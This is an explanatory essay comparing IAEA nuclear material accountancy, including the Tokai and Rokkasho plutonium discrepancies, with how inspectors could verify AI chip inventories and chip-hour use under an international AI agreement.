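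One significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is usually more than a single spent assembly contains. A new assembly for a pressurised-water reactor, the more common kind of light-water reactor, holds about 450 kg of uranium, and about 1 percent of that ends up as plutonium. That is roughly 4.5 kg per assembly, so two assemblies would be needed to reach 8 kg. Boiling-water reactors use smaller assemblies, so about five would be needed. Inspectors must therefore notice the loss of a few assemblies from a stock of several hundred, which is feasible because they can look at every one.

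If the material unaccounted for (MUF) is not zero, the agency checks the facility's records to find out where the item went. Most discrepancies are clerical errors. At a site with several reactors, inspectors count the fuel assemblies at all of them at the same time, or watch the other reactors closely while they count at one, so that the operator cannot use an assembly from one reactor to hide a shortage at another.

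### Checking that the building matches its drawings

A correct count does not rule out secret plutonium production. According to the 1985 booklet, an operator could make plutonium from undeclared uranium hidden in the fuel assemblies in place of inert parts. Design information verification, which starts long before there is any fuel to count, is partly meant to prevent such concealment.

A state with a comprehensive agreement must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility or authorises somebody else to build one. During construction, inspectors may photograph the moulds for the concrete before the builders pour it, since nobody can see a hidden duct afterwards. Later they walk through the plant with detailed plans and look for anything the plans do not show. They also verify the plant's maximum capacity, which limits how much an operator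 could produce by misusing it. The state must report later changes to the plant, and inspectors check those too.

The agency also draws up an essential equipment list of the equipment, systems and structures a plant needs to do its declared work. If an operator says that a reactor is out of service, inspectors can check the listed items to see whether it could run. According to the IAEA's glossary, a facility counts as decommissioned only when operations have stopped for good, the nuclear material is gone, and the essential equipment has been removed or made inoperable. An empty reactor that could still run therefore remains under safeguards.

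### The same boundary around Colossus 2

Colossus 2, which xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, when Epoch AI estimated its computing equipment at 946 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server. At that rate, the campus could run about 730,000 H100s. Newer chips each draw more power, so the real number is probably lower, but still in the hundreds of thousands.

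One could draw a material balance area around the whole campus and choose measurement points much as at a reactor.

| At the reactor | At the data center | What the operator would record |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of fresh fuel | Loading dock, inbound | Serial numbers, compared with the supplier's shipping list |
| Fresh-fuel store | Spares store | Chips not yet installed |
| Core | Server halls | Serial number and rack position of each chip |
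| Regrouping of rods from dismantled assemblies | Repair bench | Chips taken out of one server and put into another |
| Spent-fuel pond | Store for retired chips | Chips waiting for resale or destruction |
| Departure of spent fuel | Loading dock, outbound | Serial number and destination |

Suppose a smaller campus opens the year with 100,000 chips across all these places, receives 12,000 and ships out 1,500, including those returned to the manufacturer for repair. The books show 110,500. If inspectors find 110,480, MUF is 20, which is more than the 16 H100s that the 2025 draft treaty would let anybody keep without monitoring. Perhaps a box of circuit boards left for repair and nobody scanned it out. Because every chip has its own number, the operator can identify the 20 missing chips and who last recorded them, which the operator of a plutonium powder plant could not do for missing powder.

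The comparison is weakest at the core, because inspectors can seal a reactor for a year or more, whereas technicians enter a server hall every day to replace parts. The 1985 booklet describes a closer match in reactors such as the Canadian CANDU, which refuel continuously while they run, using many small fuel bundles. Inspectors cannot see into the core or seal it, so the agency put automatic bundle counters and closed-circuit television on the routes fuel takes out of the reactor. The equivalent at a data center would be to spend less effort on the halls and put scanners and cameras at every exit large enough for a server. But a single H100 board fits in a backpack, so nearly every door would need them.

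Design information verification could begin with floor plans, power feeds, cooling capacity and the fibre-optic links that leave the site. Inspectors who visited before the walls were closed could look for server rooms missing from the plans, a search that Baker's treaty scenario also includes. An essential equipment list might name the transformers, cooling plant and fast network switches. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips cannot work without racks, cooling and networking, so chips stacked on a table are visibly idle.

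Inspectors would learn less from this than they do at a reactor. Plutonium production needs a reactor, which is hard to mistake for anything else, while an AI server will run in any room with enough electricity and cooling. A hall whose AI chips have been removed may also keep operating as an ordinary data center, with most of the equipment on the list still in place. Whether it counted as decommissioned would then depend almost entirely on where the chips had gone.

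### Inventory reports and inspections

Inspectors need a list to check their count against. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. One such tool is the physical inventory listing, in which a facility reports the type, quantity, form and location of all its nuclear material. Its counterpart is a "Hardware Inventory Report" for each data center, which would cover the AI chips, the ordinary processors that control them, circuit boards, memory, storage, network hardware and cooling systems. Operators would submit it confidentially to a verification authority, much as states send their declarations to the IAEA.

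Krawec judged each tool by its technical complexity, the cooperation it requires, the political interest in it and the time it would take. Krawec rated the hardware report "low" because it needs a central body that can compel developers to report, and no such body exists. Voluntary reporting by companies was rated "medium", and a public database of open-source information about AI "high", since researchers could build one without permission.

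This low rating is weak evidence about whether the counting itself would work. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chips and their owners as highly feasible within a year, assuming governments badly want an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes physical inspection as deployable today. Krawec's reason also applies less to a single government, which already has authority over the companies on its territory. A national regulator could require such a report before an international body existed to read it. To support inspections, the report would need to list every chip by serial number and rack position, because inspectors could not ask to see a particular chip if the report gave only a total for each chip model.

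Scher and Thiergart describe a deliberately low-tech procedure, similar to Baker's scenario, in which countries register the AI chips in each declared data center and inspectors check a random sample on site. If routine visits would leave enough time to move chips and use them elsewhere, Scher and Thiergart would add cameras trained on the chips and joint monitoring of the entrances, which arms-control treaties already provide for at weapons plants. They also suggest gathering chips into fewer buildings, since a company can own chips without keeping them on its own premises.

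They see the starting inventory as the main technical obstacle. Millions of AI chips were already in use in 2024, and as far as they know, nobody had tracked them centrally. The IAEA has a similar difficulty with the first list a state submits when it comes under safeguards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The amount of labour depends mostly on how many chips the inspectors have to check.

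### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a site declares N chips and r of them have gone. Inspectors draw n serial numbers at random from the list and ask the operator to produce those chips. Any one missing chip stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all r of them stay out with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. If β is the risk of failure that the inspectors are willing to accept, they can set this expression equal to β and solve for n:

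n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r))

For 95 percent detection, β is 0.05. The table shows the formula's results for a site with 100,000 chips. The last column is calculated assuming five minutes per check and an eight-hour working day.

| Chips missing | Chips to check | Working days for one inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | 3 |
| 100 | about 2,950 | 31 |
| 16 | about 17,000 | 177 |

A sample of 300 is easy to manage, and it fits the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 960 H100s could reach in a month. Detecting the loss of 16 chips would require a random sample of 17,000. With eight chips to a server, that sample would involve about 9,700 of the site's 12,500 servers, so the inspectors might as well count every chip.

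The number of checks needed to detect a given loss grows in proportion to the number of chips at the site. With 730,000 chips, inspectors would need nearly 2,200 checks to detect the same loss of 1,000. Larger sites are easier to find but harder to audit for a loss of that size, even though 1,000 stolen chips are equally useful whatever site they come from.

The IAEA has met this problem at critical assemblies, research installations where scientists test different arrangements of reactor fuel. The largest have up to hundreds of thousands of small plates, pins or rods, which the scientists keep moving. The agency samples these items and seals as many as it can in their drawers and storage cells. During a count, it also uses seals to stop anyone from presenting the same item twice. The IAEA put the routine effort in 1985 at about 170 to 280 inspector-days a year for a large installation, more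 than ten times the figure for a power reactor. This is probably a more realistic guide to the work at a large data center than the power reactor figure. Sealed racks would help, since an inspector could check one seal instead of dozens of chips, but this advantage is lost whenever a technician has to open the rack.

A sample drawn from the operator's list can reveal that listed chips are missing, but it can't reveal chips that the operator left off the list, perhaps because they arrived illegally. To find those, inspectors also have to pick rack positions at random, read the serial numbers of the chips there, and look them up on the list. Warehouse auditors routinely do both checks.

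### What a check has to establish

The formula assumes that inspectors never mistake a substitute for the declared chip. If they recognise a substitute only half the time, they need twice as many checks, or about 600 to detect the loss of 1,000 chips. They have to establish that each chip in the sample has the right serial number, is genuine and works.

Reading a chip's label is the quickest check and the easiest to defeat, because anybody can print a label. Inspectors could instead read the chip's serial number electronically, but the operator controls the server that displays it. A better method is to send the chip a random message and have it sign the reply with a secret key stored inside it. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable state. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another device answer in its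 place.

Inspectors may have to look inside a chip to be sure it is genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open research problem how to check that a chip's scanned layout matches its published design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes destroying a few chips to examine them. The framework describes this level as not yet technically and organisationally feasible.

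Testing whether a chip works is easier. The inspector gives the chip a calculation that only a chip of the declared type could finish within a set time. The server has to be off the network during the test, or a chip in another building could do the calculation.

Inspectors would need this test even though it interrupts paying customers, because a large site always has some dead chips, and each is genuine and has a valid serial number. An operator could leave these in the racks, send working ones elsewhere and pass every identity check. Fuel assemblies are less vulnerable to this trick, since a spent assembly that no longer produces useful power still contains its plutonium. Smugglers of Nvidia chips have already deceived inspectors, so an inspectorate would have to assume that operators will try to do the same.

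The IAEA plans for gross defects, where most of the declared material is missing from an item, partial defects, and bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing. An empty casing would be a gross defect, and an older chip with a newer label could be a partial one. Chips have an advantage with bias defects, which hardly arise because nobody can take 2 percent of every chip in a building and assemble the pieces into new ones. At a powder plant, bias defects may be impossible to tell from measurement error.

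Even if every chip passes inspection, an operator with two halls could have the same chips counted twice by moving them overnight from the hall inspectors had finished to the one they had yet to check. To prevent this, inspectors would have to forbid movements during the count, seal the racks they had checked, or inspect both halls at once, as they do with neighbouring reactors.

### Megawatts as a cross-check

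Chips need electricity to run, and inspectors can meter a power line without seeing any customer's data. Scher and Thiergart propose "power accounting", which compares a data center's actual draw with the draw expected from its declared chips, to gain confidence that it has no undeclared ones. If a site declared 100,000 H100s and little else but drew 400 megawatts, it would have to explain why it was using far more power than those chips need.

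Electricity use is too coarse a measure to reveal smaller discrepancies. At Colossus 2, a 1 percent error in the expected draw would be about 9.5 megawatts, enough to power 7,300 H100s. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in four days. An error of this size is likely because a chip's power draw varies with its workload. Scher and Thiergart add that the comparison becomes difficult when a site mixes older chips with newer ones, or AI chips with ordinary processors.

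Power data are especially poor evidence that no chips are missing. If an operator removed 1,000 chips, the site's power draw would fall by 1.3 megawatts, but the operator could make up the difference by running the remaining chips harder or switching on heaters. Undeclared chips are harder to hide because they add to the site's power draw, but the operator could power them from a separate generator.

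The amount of computing a megawatt can support also changes as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the performance of AI chips per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so if an operator replaced all the chips after three years, the same power supply would support roughly four times as much computing. At a reactor, inspectors can use the power history to estimate how much plutonium should have formed in the fuel, and the relationship between power and plutonium stays the same as long as the fuel and the reactor design do.

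Megawatts are therefore useful for choosing which sites to visit and for catching gross lies about their size. Scher and colleagues write that monitoring power draw, heat and network traffic from outside can give "some clues" about what a data center is doing.

### Where the boundary blurs

A reactor stands on its own site and usually has one operator. AI chips often share a building with other computers, and ordinary computing accounted for more than 80 percent of data-center electricity when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Some of those buildings also run classified government networks, which no state would readily show to foreign inspectors. One could draw the boundary around the AI halls alone, as the IAEA allows for process steps that involve commercial secrets. Every door to the rest of the building would then be a measurement point, and inspectors would still need some assurance that no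 AI chips were on the other side. For more sensitive sites, the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would permit more automated checks and less physical access.

In some data centers, several companies keep their own servers in locked cages, and the landlord may know how much power each cage uses but not what is inside. Each cage would probably have to be its own material balance area, with the tenant responsible for the reports. A cloud customer uses the provider's chips over the internet, so a change of customer does not alter the chip count and cannot be diversion, though it may be misuse.

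Construction also makes the boundary harder to define. A large AI campus may open one hall while builders are still working on the next, and the operator may replace a whole generation of chips within a few years. Inspectors would have to verify new design information almost continuously, and they could not close the site for six weeks to take inventory.

Training spread over several sites is a more serious difficulty because it undermines the reason for having separate areas. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, and researchers have been reducing the amount of data that distant chips need to exchange. Scher and Thiergart consider a run split among 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. They think a state that wanted to break a treaty would readily accept a penalty of, say, 30 percent. If the whole penalty were extra time, 100,000 chips that could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days at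 one site would need about 38 days across 20 sites.

Nuclear inspectors also have to consider small diversions from many places. But plutonium taken from eight plants has to be brought together before it can become a bomb, and somebody may notice the transport. Chips at different sites can contribute to one training run without leaving their declared racks. All 20 accounts would balance, and inspectors would find no diversion because no chips had been moved.

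IAEA practice offers a partial remedy. The agency may combine areas at distinct sites into one account, and it can use a "catch-all" material balance area for small holdings scattered across a state. Inspectors then need far fewer checks. Suppose 1,000 chips are missing, 50 from each of the 20 sites. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss at each site separately, inspectors need about 290 checks per site, or 5,800 altogether. With one combined list, they need only about 300, or 15 per site. But they would have to visit all the sites at about the same time, or someone could move chips from inspected sites to those not yet inspected.

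A combined account still doesn't show what the chips are doing together. For that, inspectors would need records of chip use or control over the links between sites. One option is to slow the connections between chips, as the draft treaty would allow. In Scher and Thiergart's example, groups of 128 chips can exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Inspectors would check this limit through design information verification, tracing cables and switches much as they trace pipes at a reactor.

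The combined account also omits any site that the state has not declared. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could hide many clusters of that size if it had the chips. They would therefore track each chip from the factory onward and treat the data center as only one place it might be.

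## Unaccounted-for plutonium at the Tokai and Rokkasho plants

A fuel assembly has a serial number until a reprocessing plant cuts it up and dissolves it in nitric acid. Its plutonium then becomes bulk material, first as a solution flowing through tanks and pipes and later as a powder. Measurements of this material almost never match the accounting records exactly.

Much of the public evidence on this problem comes from Japan. A reprocessing plant began operating at Tokai, on the coast north-east of Tokyo, in 1977, followed in 1988 by a plant there that makes reactor fuel from plutonium. A much larger reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the north of Japan's main island, has so far run only in tests. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, described it as the only large commercial reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards.

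### Why the books never close exactly

To find out how much plutonium is in a tank, the operator measures the volume of liquid, sends a sample to a laboratory and multiplies the volume by the concentration. Each step introduces some error. Random errors make some results too high and others too low, so they partly cancel over many batches. A systematic error, such as a gauge always reading half a percent high, recurs in every batch and does not cancel.

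Some of the material, called hold-up, also stays behind in the equipment. Powder sticks to the inside of glove boxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves) and settles in cracks and corners, and it stays there after the operator clears the line for stocktaking. Hold-up is still in the building but missing from the physical inventory, and it can grow from year to year. The operator eventually has to take the equipment apart and clean it to find out how much is there.

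Some plutonium also leaves with the waste. A little clings to the metal tubes that held the fuel, and some ends up in sludge and radioactive liquid. The operator subtracts this plutonium from the books, but it is much harder to measure than the plutonium in the clean product.

The last source of discrepancy is the shipper/receiver difference, the gap between what the sender says is in a batch and what the receiver measures. This gap can be large at a reprocessing plant because the power station sending the spent fuel cannot weigh the plutonium sealed inside it, and instead calculates the amount from how the reactor has run. The reprocessing plant makes the first measurement, after dissolving the fuel. If the power station's computer program overestimates plutonium production by 2 percent, about 2 percent of the plutonium will appear to have gone missing in transit.

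### How large a discrepancy is normal

Inspectors therefore need to know how large a discrepancy measurement error alone would produce. The usual measure is sigma-MUF, written σMUF, which is the standard deviation of the material unaccounted for (MUF). If the errors in the opening stock, the increases, the decreases and the closing stock are independent, they combine as

σMUF = √(σPB² + σX² + σY² + σPE²).

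The plutonium powder plant in the earlier example had a MUF of 0.5 kg. If each of its two inventories has an error of 0.2 kg, and its receipts and shipments have errors of 0.1 kg each, σMUF is about 0.32 kg. A plant with no diversion would show an apparent loss of 0.5 kg or more about 6 percent of the time, so the figure is worth checking but does not prove that plutonium was diverted.

The IAEA publishes the relative error it expects when different types of plant close a material balance. It set these values in the 1970s based on operating experience and considers them achievable in normal operation.

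| Type of plant or store | Expected error of the balance |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Separate scrap store | 4% |
| Separate waste store | 25% |

An error of 1 percent sounds small, and for most industrial purposes it would be.

### What 1 percent amounts to at Rokkasho

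Rokkasho would reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year at full capacity, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Spent fuel is usually about 1 percent plutonium, so this fuel would contain roughly 8 tonnes of it. With one material balance a year and a measurement error of 1 percent, σMUF would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. Suppose they accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. They then have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg, because measurement error at an honest plant would produce a larger apparent loss 5 percent of the time. A real loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, since measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To raise the chance of detection to 95 percent, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations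 larger:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput = 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg.

That is about 33 significant quantities. If someone removed one significant quantity (8 kg) during the year, the alarm would have about a 6 percent chance of going off, compared with 5 percent if nothing were missing. To detect 8 kg reliably with one balance a year, the plant would have to measure its plutonium to within 0.03 percent.

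Accepting more false alarms would improve detection only to a limited extent. Lyman argues that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the public would tolerate more false alarms for the sake of security, as it does at airports. But quadrupling the false alarm rate to 20 percent would lower the smallest detectable loss at Rokkasho only to about 200 kg.

### The record at Tokai

Soon after the Tokai fuel plant opened in 1988, its operator, a state-owned company called PNC, noticed that an unusual amount of powder was staying in the equipment, a problem known as hold-up. PNC and experts from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, built a detector to measure the plutonium through the walls of the glove boxes. By 1994, the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The detector had an uncertainty of around 15 percent, or 10 kg, so even if all the missing plutonium was in the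 glove boxes, the measurement could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

According to Lyman, the IAEA wanted PNC to cut the glove boxes open, and PNC resisted. The dispute continued until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research group critical of the plutonium industry, made it public in 1994. PNC then spent $100 million to shut the plant down, recover the powder and replace the old glove boxes. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF had fallen below 10 kg. The explanation was correct, but confirming it took more than two years after the disclosure, and the plutonium still unaccounted for could have exceeded one significant quantity.

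Such plants can also appear to gain plutonium. *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, published by CNIC, a Tokyo group opposed to nuclear power, lists an apparent gain of 11.8 kg at Japan's plutonium fuel plant in one year. This suggests that some of the earlier or later figures were wrong by more than a significant quantity.

The larger and better-known discrepancy arose at the Tokai reprocessing plant. On 28 January 2003, the government announced that since 1977 the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). It had extracted about 6.9 tonnes, so the shortfall was nearly 3 percent.

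The 206 kg of plutonium that headlines called missing was a cumulative shipper/receiver difference up to September 2002, according to Japan's science ministry (2003) in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況*. It was the amount of plutonium that power stations had calculated was in the fuel, minus the amount that Tokai had measured after dissolving it. The ministry attributed the difference to errors in the reactor calculations, underestimates of the plutonium left on the metal tubes, and radioactive decay while the fuel was in storage.

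On 1 April 2003, the ministry published corrected accounts. It attributed 106 kg to high-level liquid waste, 29 kg to decay and 12 kg to the tubes. This left 59 kg. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the ministry attributed this remainder to the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor produces. The ministry also said that the IAEA had endorsed its findings. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these figures to the kilogram, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

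The explanation is plausible, since every item on the list is a known source of error at such plants, but it came very late. Inspectors had been visiting the plant since 1977, but according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA and Japan agreed only in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks. The corrected figures came seven years later. If somebody had taken 8 kg in the plant's first year, they could have had a weapon for about 25 years before the accounts were settled.

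### More frequent balances

One remedy is to close the balance more often. If Rokkasho closed it weekly, about 154 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant in each period, and 1 percent of that is 1.5 kg. By the same formula, inspectors could then detect an abrupt loss of about 5 kg, less than a significant quantity.

But a full stocktaking of a large plant takes about a week, including the cleaning, so the plant would have no time left for production. Near-real-time accountancy is meant to avoid this. The operator keeps detailed records of stocks and movements, including the error of each measurement, and gives them to the IAEA almost immediately. Production continues, and the operator estimates the material in any pipe or vessel where it can't be measured.

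These estimates bring back some of the error that the shorter period removed. Suppose the equipment holds 500 kg of plutonium at any moment, and each weekly estimate of that stock is uncertain by 1 percent, or 5 kg. The weekly balance depends on two such estimates, so the smallest detectable loss rises from 5 kg to about 24 kg.

Theft is harder to detect when it is gradual. Someone who steals 8 kg over a year takes only about 150 grams a week, far too little to trigger a weekly alarm. Inspectors can look for such losses by adding up the weekly results. If the weekly errors in receipts and shipments are independent, many of them cancel, and the yearly total could reveal a loss of about 37 kg. If one faulty gauge distorts all 52 results in the same direction, its errors don't cancel, and the smallest detectable loss rises back to about 263 kg. Weekly tests also produce more false alarms, between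 two and three a year at a 5 percent rate, and someone has to investigate each one.

In 2001, the operator of the Thorp reprocessing plant in England and European inspectors described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. A pipe feeding one of the measuring tanks later began to leak, and about 190 kg of plutonium ran onto the floor of a sealed cell. Lyman writes that the plant's accountants noticed an unusual shipper/receiver difference only in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. The safety instruments, several of which were broken, had still not detected the leak. The accountancy fell far short of the goal of detecting an 8 kg loss within a month, though it did eventually reveal a real loss that nobody had reported.

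### Cameras, seals and resident inspectors

Cameras and seals make it harder to take plutonium out unnoticed, because a thief has to get it through a door or a pipe that inspectors are watching. They do not improve the measurements, though intact seals save inspectors from repeating them, as at a reactor.

Seals can also be broken by mistake. In March and April 2008, workers at Rokkasho twice broke official seals in the uranium store while checking a crane, according to the science ministry's *国際規制物資の移動を監視するために必要な封印のき損について* (2008). The ministry attributed both breaks to carelessness, but an inspector who finds a broken seal still cannot assume that no material has moved.

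Inspectors who are present whenever the plant is running can watch transfers and take samples before the operator empties a tank. They can also give the operator a reference material of known composition to measure, which may reveal a systematic error or a falsified instrument. This check would directly help with the faulty gauge. At Rokkasho, however, the IAEA shares its on-site laboratory with the operator, partly to save money, and Lyman points out that this creates a risk of tampering.

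### Can accountancy meet its own goal?

Marvin Miller, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of this objection in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute. Miller calculated that yearly balances at Rokkasho could reliably detect only losses above 246 kg. This is slightly less than the figure above because Miller assumed a slightly lower throughput. Miller argued that the IAEA's goal of detecting the loss of 8 kg within a month was a fair test of whether safeguards worked, and that safeguards at large plutonium plants failed it.

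The IAEA had already adopted a looser target for such plants, based on what measurements could realistically detect. It dropped this target from its revised criteria in 1991. Some observers saw this as a return to stricter standards, but Lyman suspected that it also served to hide an embarrassing number. The expected error for plutonium reprocessing was 1 percent when Miller wrote, and Lyman found that it was the same in 2001. The agency's 2022 glossary still gives 1 percent.

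Later critics have gone further. *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), by the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas, concluded that the agency could not detect in time the removal of enough material for many bombs, and called for a halt to the spread of these plants. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* questions the size of the significant quantity. It cites an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a state with medium technical skill could make a 20-kiloton bomb from 3.5 kg of plutonium. At that amount per bomb, a loss of 263 kg would be enough for 75 bombs.

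The IAEA says it does not base its conclusions on the size of the MUF alone, because it also uses cameras, seals and design checks. When the Tokai figures came out in 2003, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei was still confident that nobody had diverted any material from the plant. The agency accepted that past measurements of the waste had been inadequate and expected the corrected amounts to agree with its own independent data.

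Actual discrepancies can also be much smaller than the expected error. CNIC's figures for Rokkasho in 2007 appear to show a MUF of only 1.3 kg in a year when the plant separated 1,880 kg of plutonium in test runs. But these figures begin at the separation stage and leave out the cutting and dissolving of the fuel, where much of the trouble at Tokai arose. A small MUF is also reassuring only if σMUF is small. If the balance had an error of 1 percent, or about 19 kg, the plant could easily have lost 8 kg and still shown a MUF of 1.3 kg.

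The critics' arithmetic is right, since it follows from the IAEA's own expected error, but the agency is also right that a thief would have to defeat more than the accounts. At a large plutonium plant, therefore, the assurance that nothing is missing comes mostly from watching the exits and the operators, and the accounts are a check against large or careless losses. This works best when the host cooperates. Lyman quotes designers of the Rokkasho system who thought the most important reason for its success was open cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator, which inspectors could hardly expect from a state that was trying to cheat.

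### Rokkasho in 2026 and the effect of size

The full-scale test of all this has yet to begin. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) counted 27 postponements of Rokkasho's completion. The official deadline is the end of March 2027, but the governor of the prefecture said there would definitely be another delay. According to Japan Nuclear Fuel's *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026), the operator finished explaining its design to the nuclear regulator on 8 June 2026 and expected to need three to four months to prepare an amended application. The plant was still unfinished in mid-September, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

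If the plant opens on time, it will start slowly. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) gives the operator's forecast of 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and 3.2 tonnes in fiscal 2030. The forecast assumes that the fuel contains less plutonium than the usual 1 percent, and at this lower ratio full capacity would yield 6.4 tonnes a year. The table applies the same 1 percent error to each amount, assumes one material balance a year, and includes a small hypothetical plant for comparison.

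| Plant | Plutonium per year | σMUF | Smallest detectable loss | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small plant | 80 kg | 0.8 kg | 2.6 kg | 0.3 |
| Rokkasho, fiscal 2027 | 600 kg | 6 kg | 20 kg | 2.5 |
| Rokkasho, fiscal 2030 | 3,200 kg | 32 kg | 105 kg | 13 |
| Rokkasho, full capacity at the forecast ratio | 6,400 kg | 64 kg | 211 kg | 26 |
| Rokkasho, full capacity at 1 percent plutonium | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |

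The instruments are equally accurate in every row. At the small plant, inspectors could detect the loss of much less than one bomb's worth of plutonium, and at a plant that handled about 240 kg a year they could still just detect a loss of 8 kg. In larger plants, the loss that could go undetected grows in proportion to the amount of plutonium handled, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. A percentage error that is harmless in a small plant can therefore leave many weapons' worth of plutonium unaccounted for in a large one. The same arithmetic applies to any account of computing power that relies on measurement.

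## Accounting for chip-hours inside a declared data center

A data center can pass every chip count and still carry out a forbidden training run, because the chips never leave their racks. To detect this, inspectors need to know what the chips were doing all year. Baker and colleagues, writing for the American research organisation RAND, describe how inspectors could use compute accounting to find out. Any computing that the operator's declared work does not explain could have gone into a secret run.

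The scheme is meant for uses of thousands of chips over several months, so a small number of unexplained chip-hours is tolerable. Baker and colleagues prefer tracking compute to tracking the other ingredients of AI because chips are specialised and bulky. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space, while electricity and water have many other uses.

### Why chip-hours behave like powder

Inspectors can count chips by serial number, but they have to measure or estimate how much computing the chips did, because two identical chips that both ran for an hour may have done very different amounts. The resulting error grows with the size of the site, as it does at a plutonium plant.

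Nobody can store chip-hours, so the account has no opening or closing stock. The MUF equation shrinks to

unexplained compute = compute delivered − compute explained by declared work.

This makes the account simpler but harder to correct than at Tokai, where the operator could eventually recover the powder. The meters have to run throughout the period, and the operator has to keep records good enough for someone to repeat the work.

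Counting the chip-hours used in a data center is easier than working out how many the declared work needed. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. To measure use, Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that feed each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect the meters.

### How much computing fits into an hour

According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation (the share of a chip's theoretical maximum computation that it performs) can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

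A chip with low utilisation is mostly waiting for data. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer piece by piece. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each piece, and it does little arithmetic between fetches. Handling many customers' requests together raises utilisation because one fetch serves all of them.

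Even a single job's operations can be counted in two ways. Model FLOP are the distinct operations the job requires, and hardware FLOP are all the operations the chip performs, including repeats. Developers often repeat operations on purpose during training. The model first processes some data (the forward pass), and the software then works backward through the same steps to find out how to adjust each parameter (the backward pass). The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and recalculating them can be quicker than keeping them in memory.

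If the forward pass takes one unit, the backward pass takes about two, so the job requires three units of model FLOP. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the hardware FLOP to four units. A chip with 53 percent hardware utilisation would then have 40 percent model utilisation. An inspector who compared metered hardware FLOP with declared model FLOP would find a quarter of the computing unexplained, even if the declaration was accurate.

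### Three ways to close the account

The simplest option is to count active chip-hours and assume that the operator worked efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × model utilisation).

Suppose 1,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the operator declares 9 × 10²³ FLOP of work. An H100 can perform at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. If inspectors assume 40 percent utilisation, the declared work accounts for about 632,000 chip-hours and leaves 88,000 unexplained. If they assume 50 percent, it accounts for only 506,000, and the unexplained remainder more than doubles to 214,000.

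Inspectors have to assume a high efficiency, because an operator who secretly worked more efficiently than they assumed would have chip-hours to spare. If they assumed 40 percent and the operator reached 50, a fifth of the site's chip-hours would be free for other work. Baker and colleagues would base the assumption on similar jobs and theoretical models, but they say significant uncertainty may remain. For training, the possible gain is limited, since developers commonly reach about 50 percent efficiency and nobody can exceed 100.

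The second option infers the number of operations from electricity:

operations delivered = energy used × operations per unit of energy

operations explained = declared model FLOP × (hardware FLOP ÷ model FLOP).

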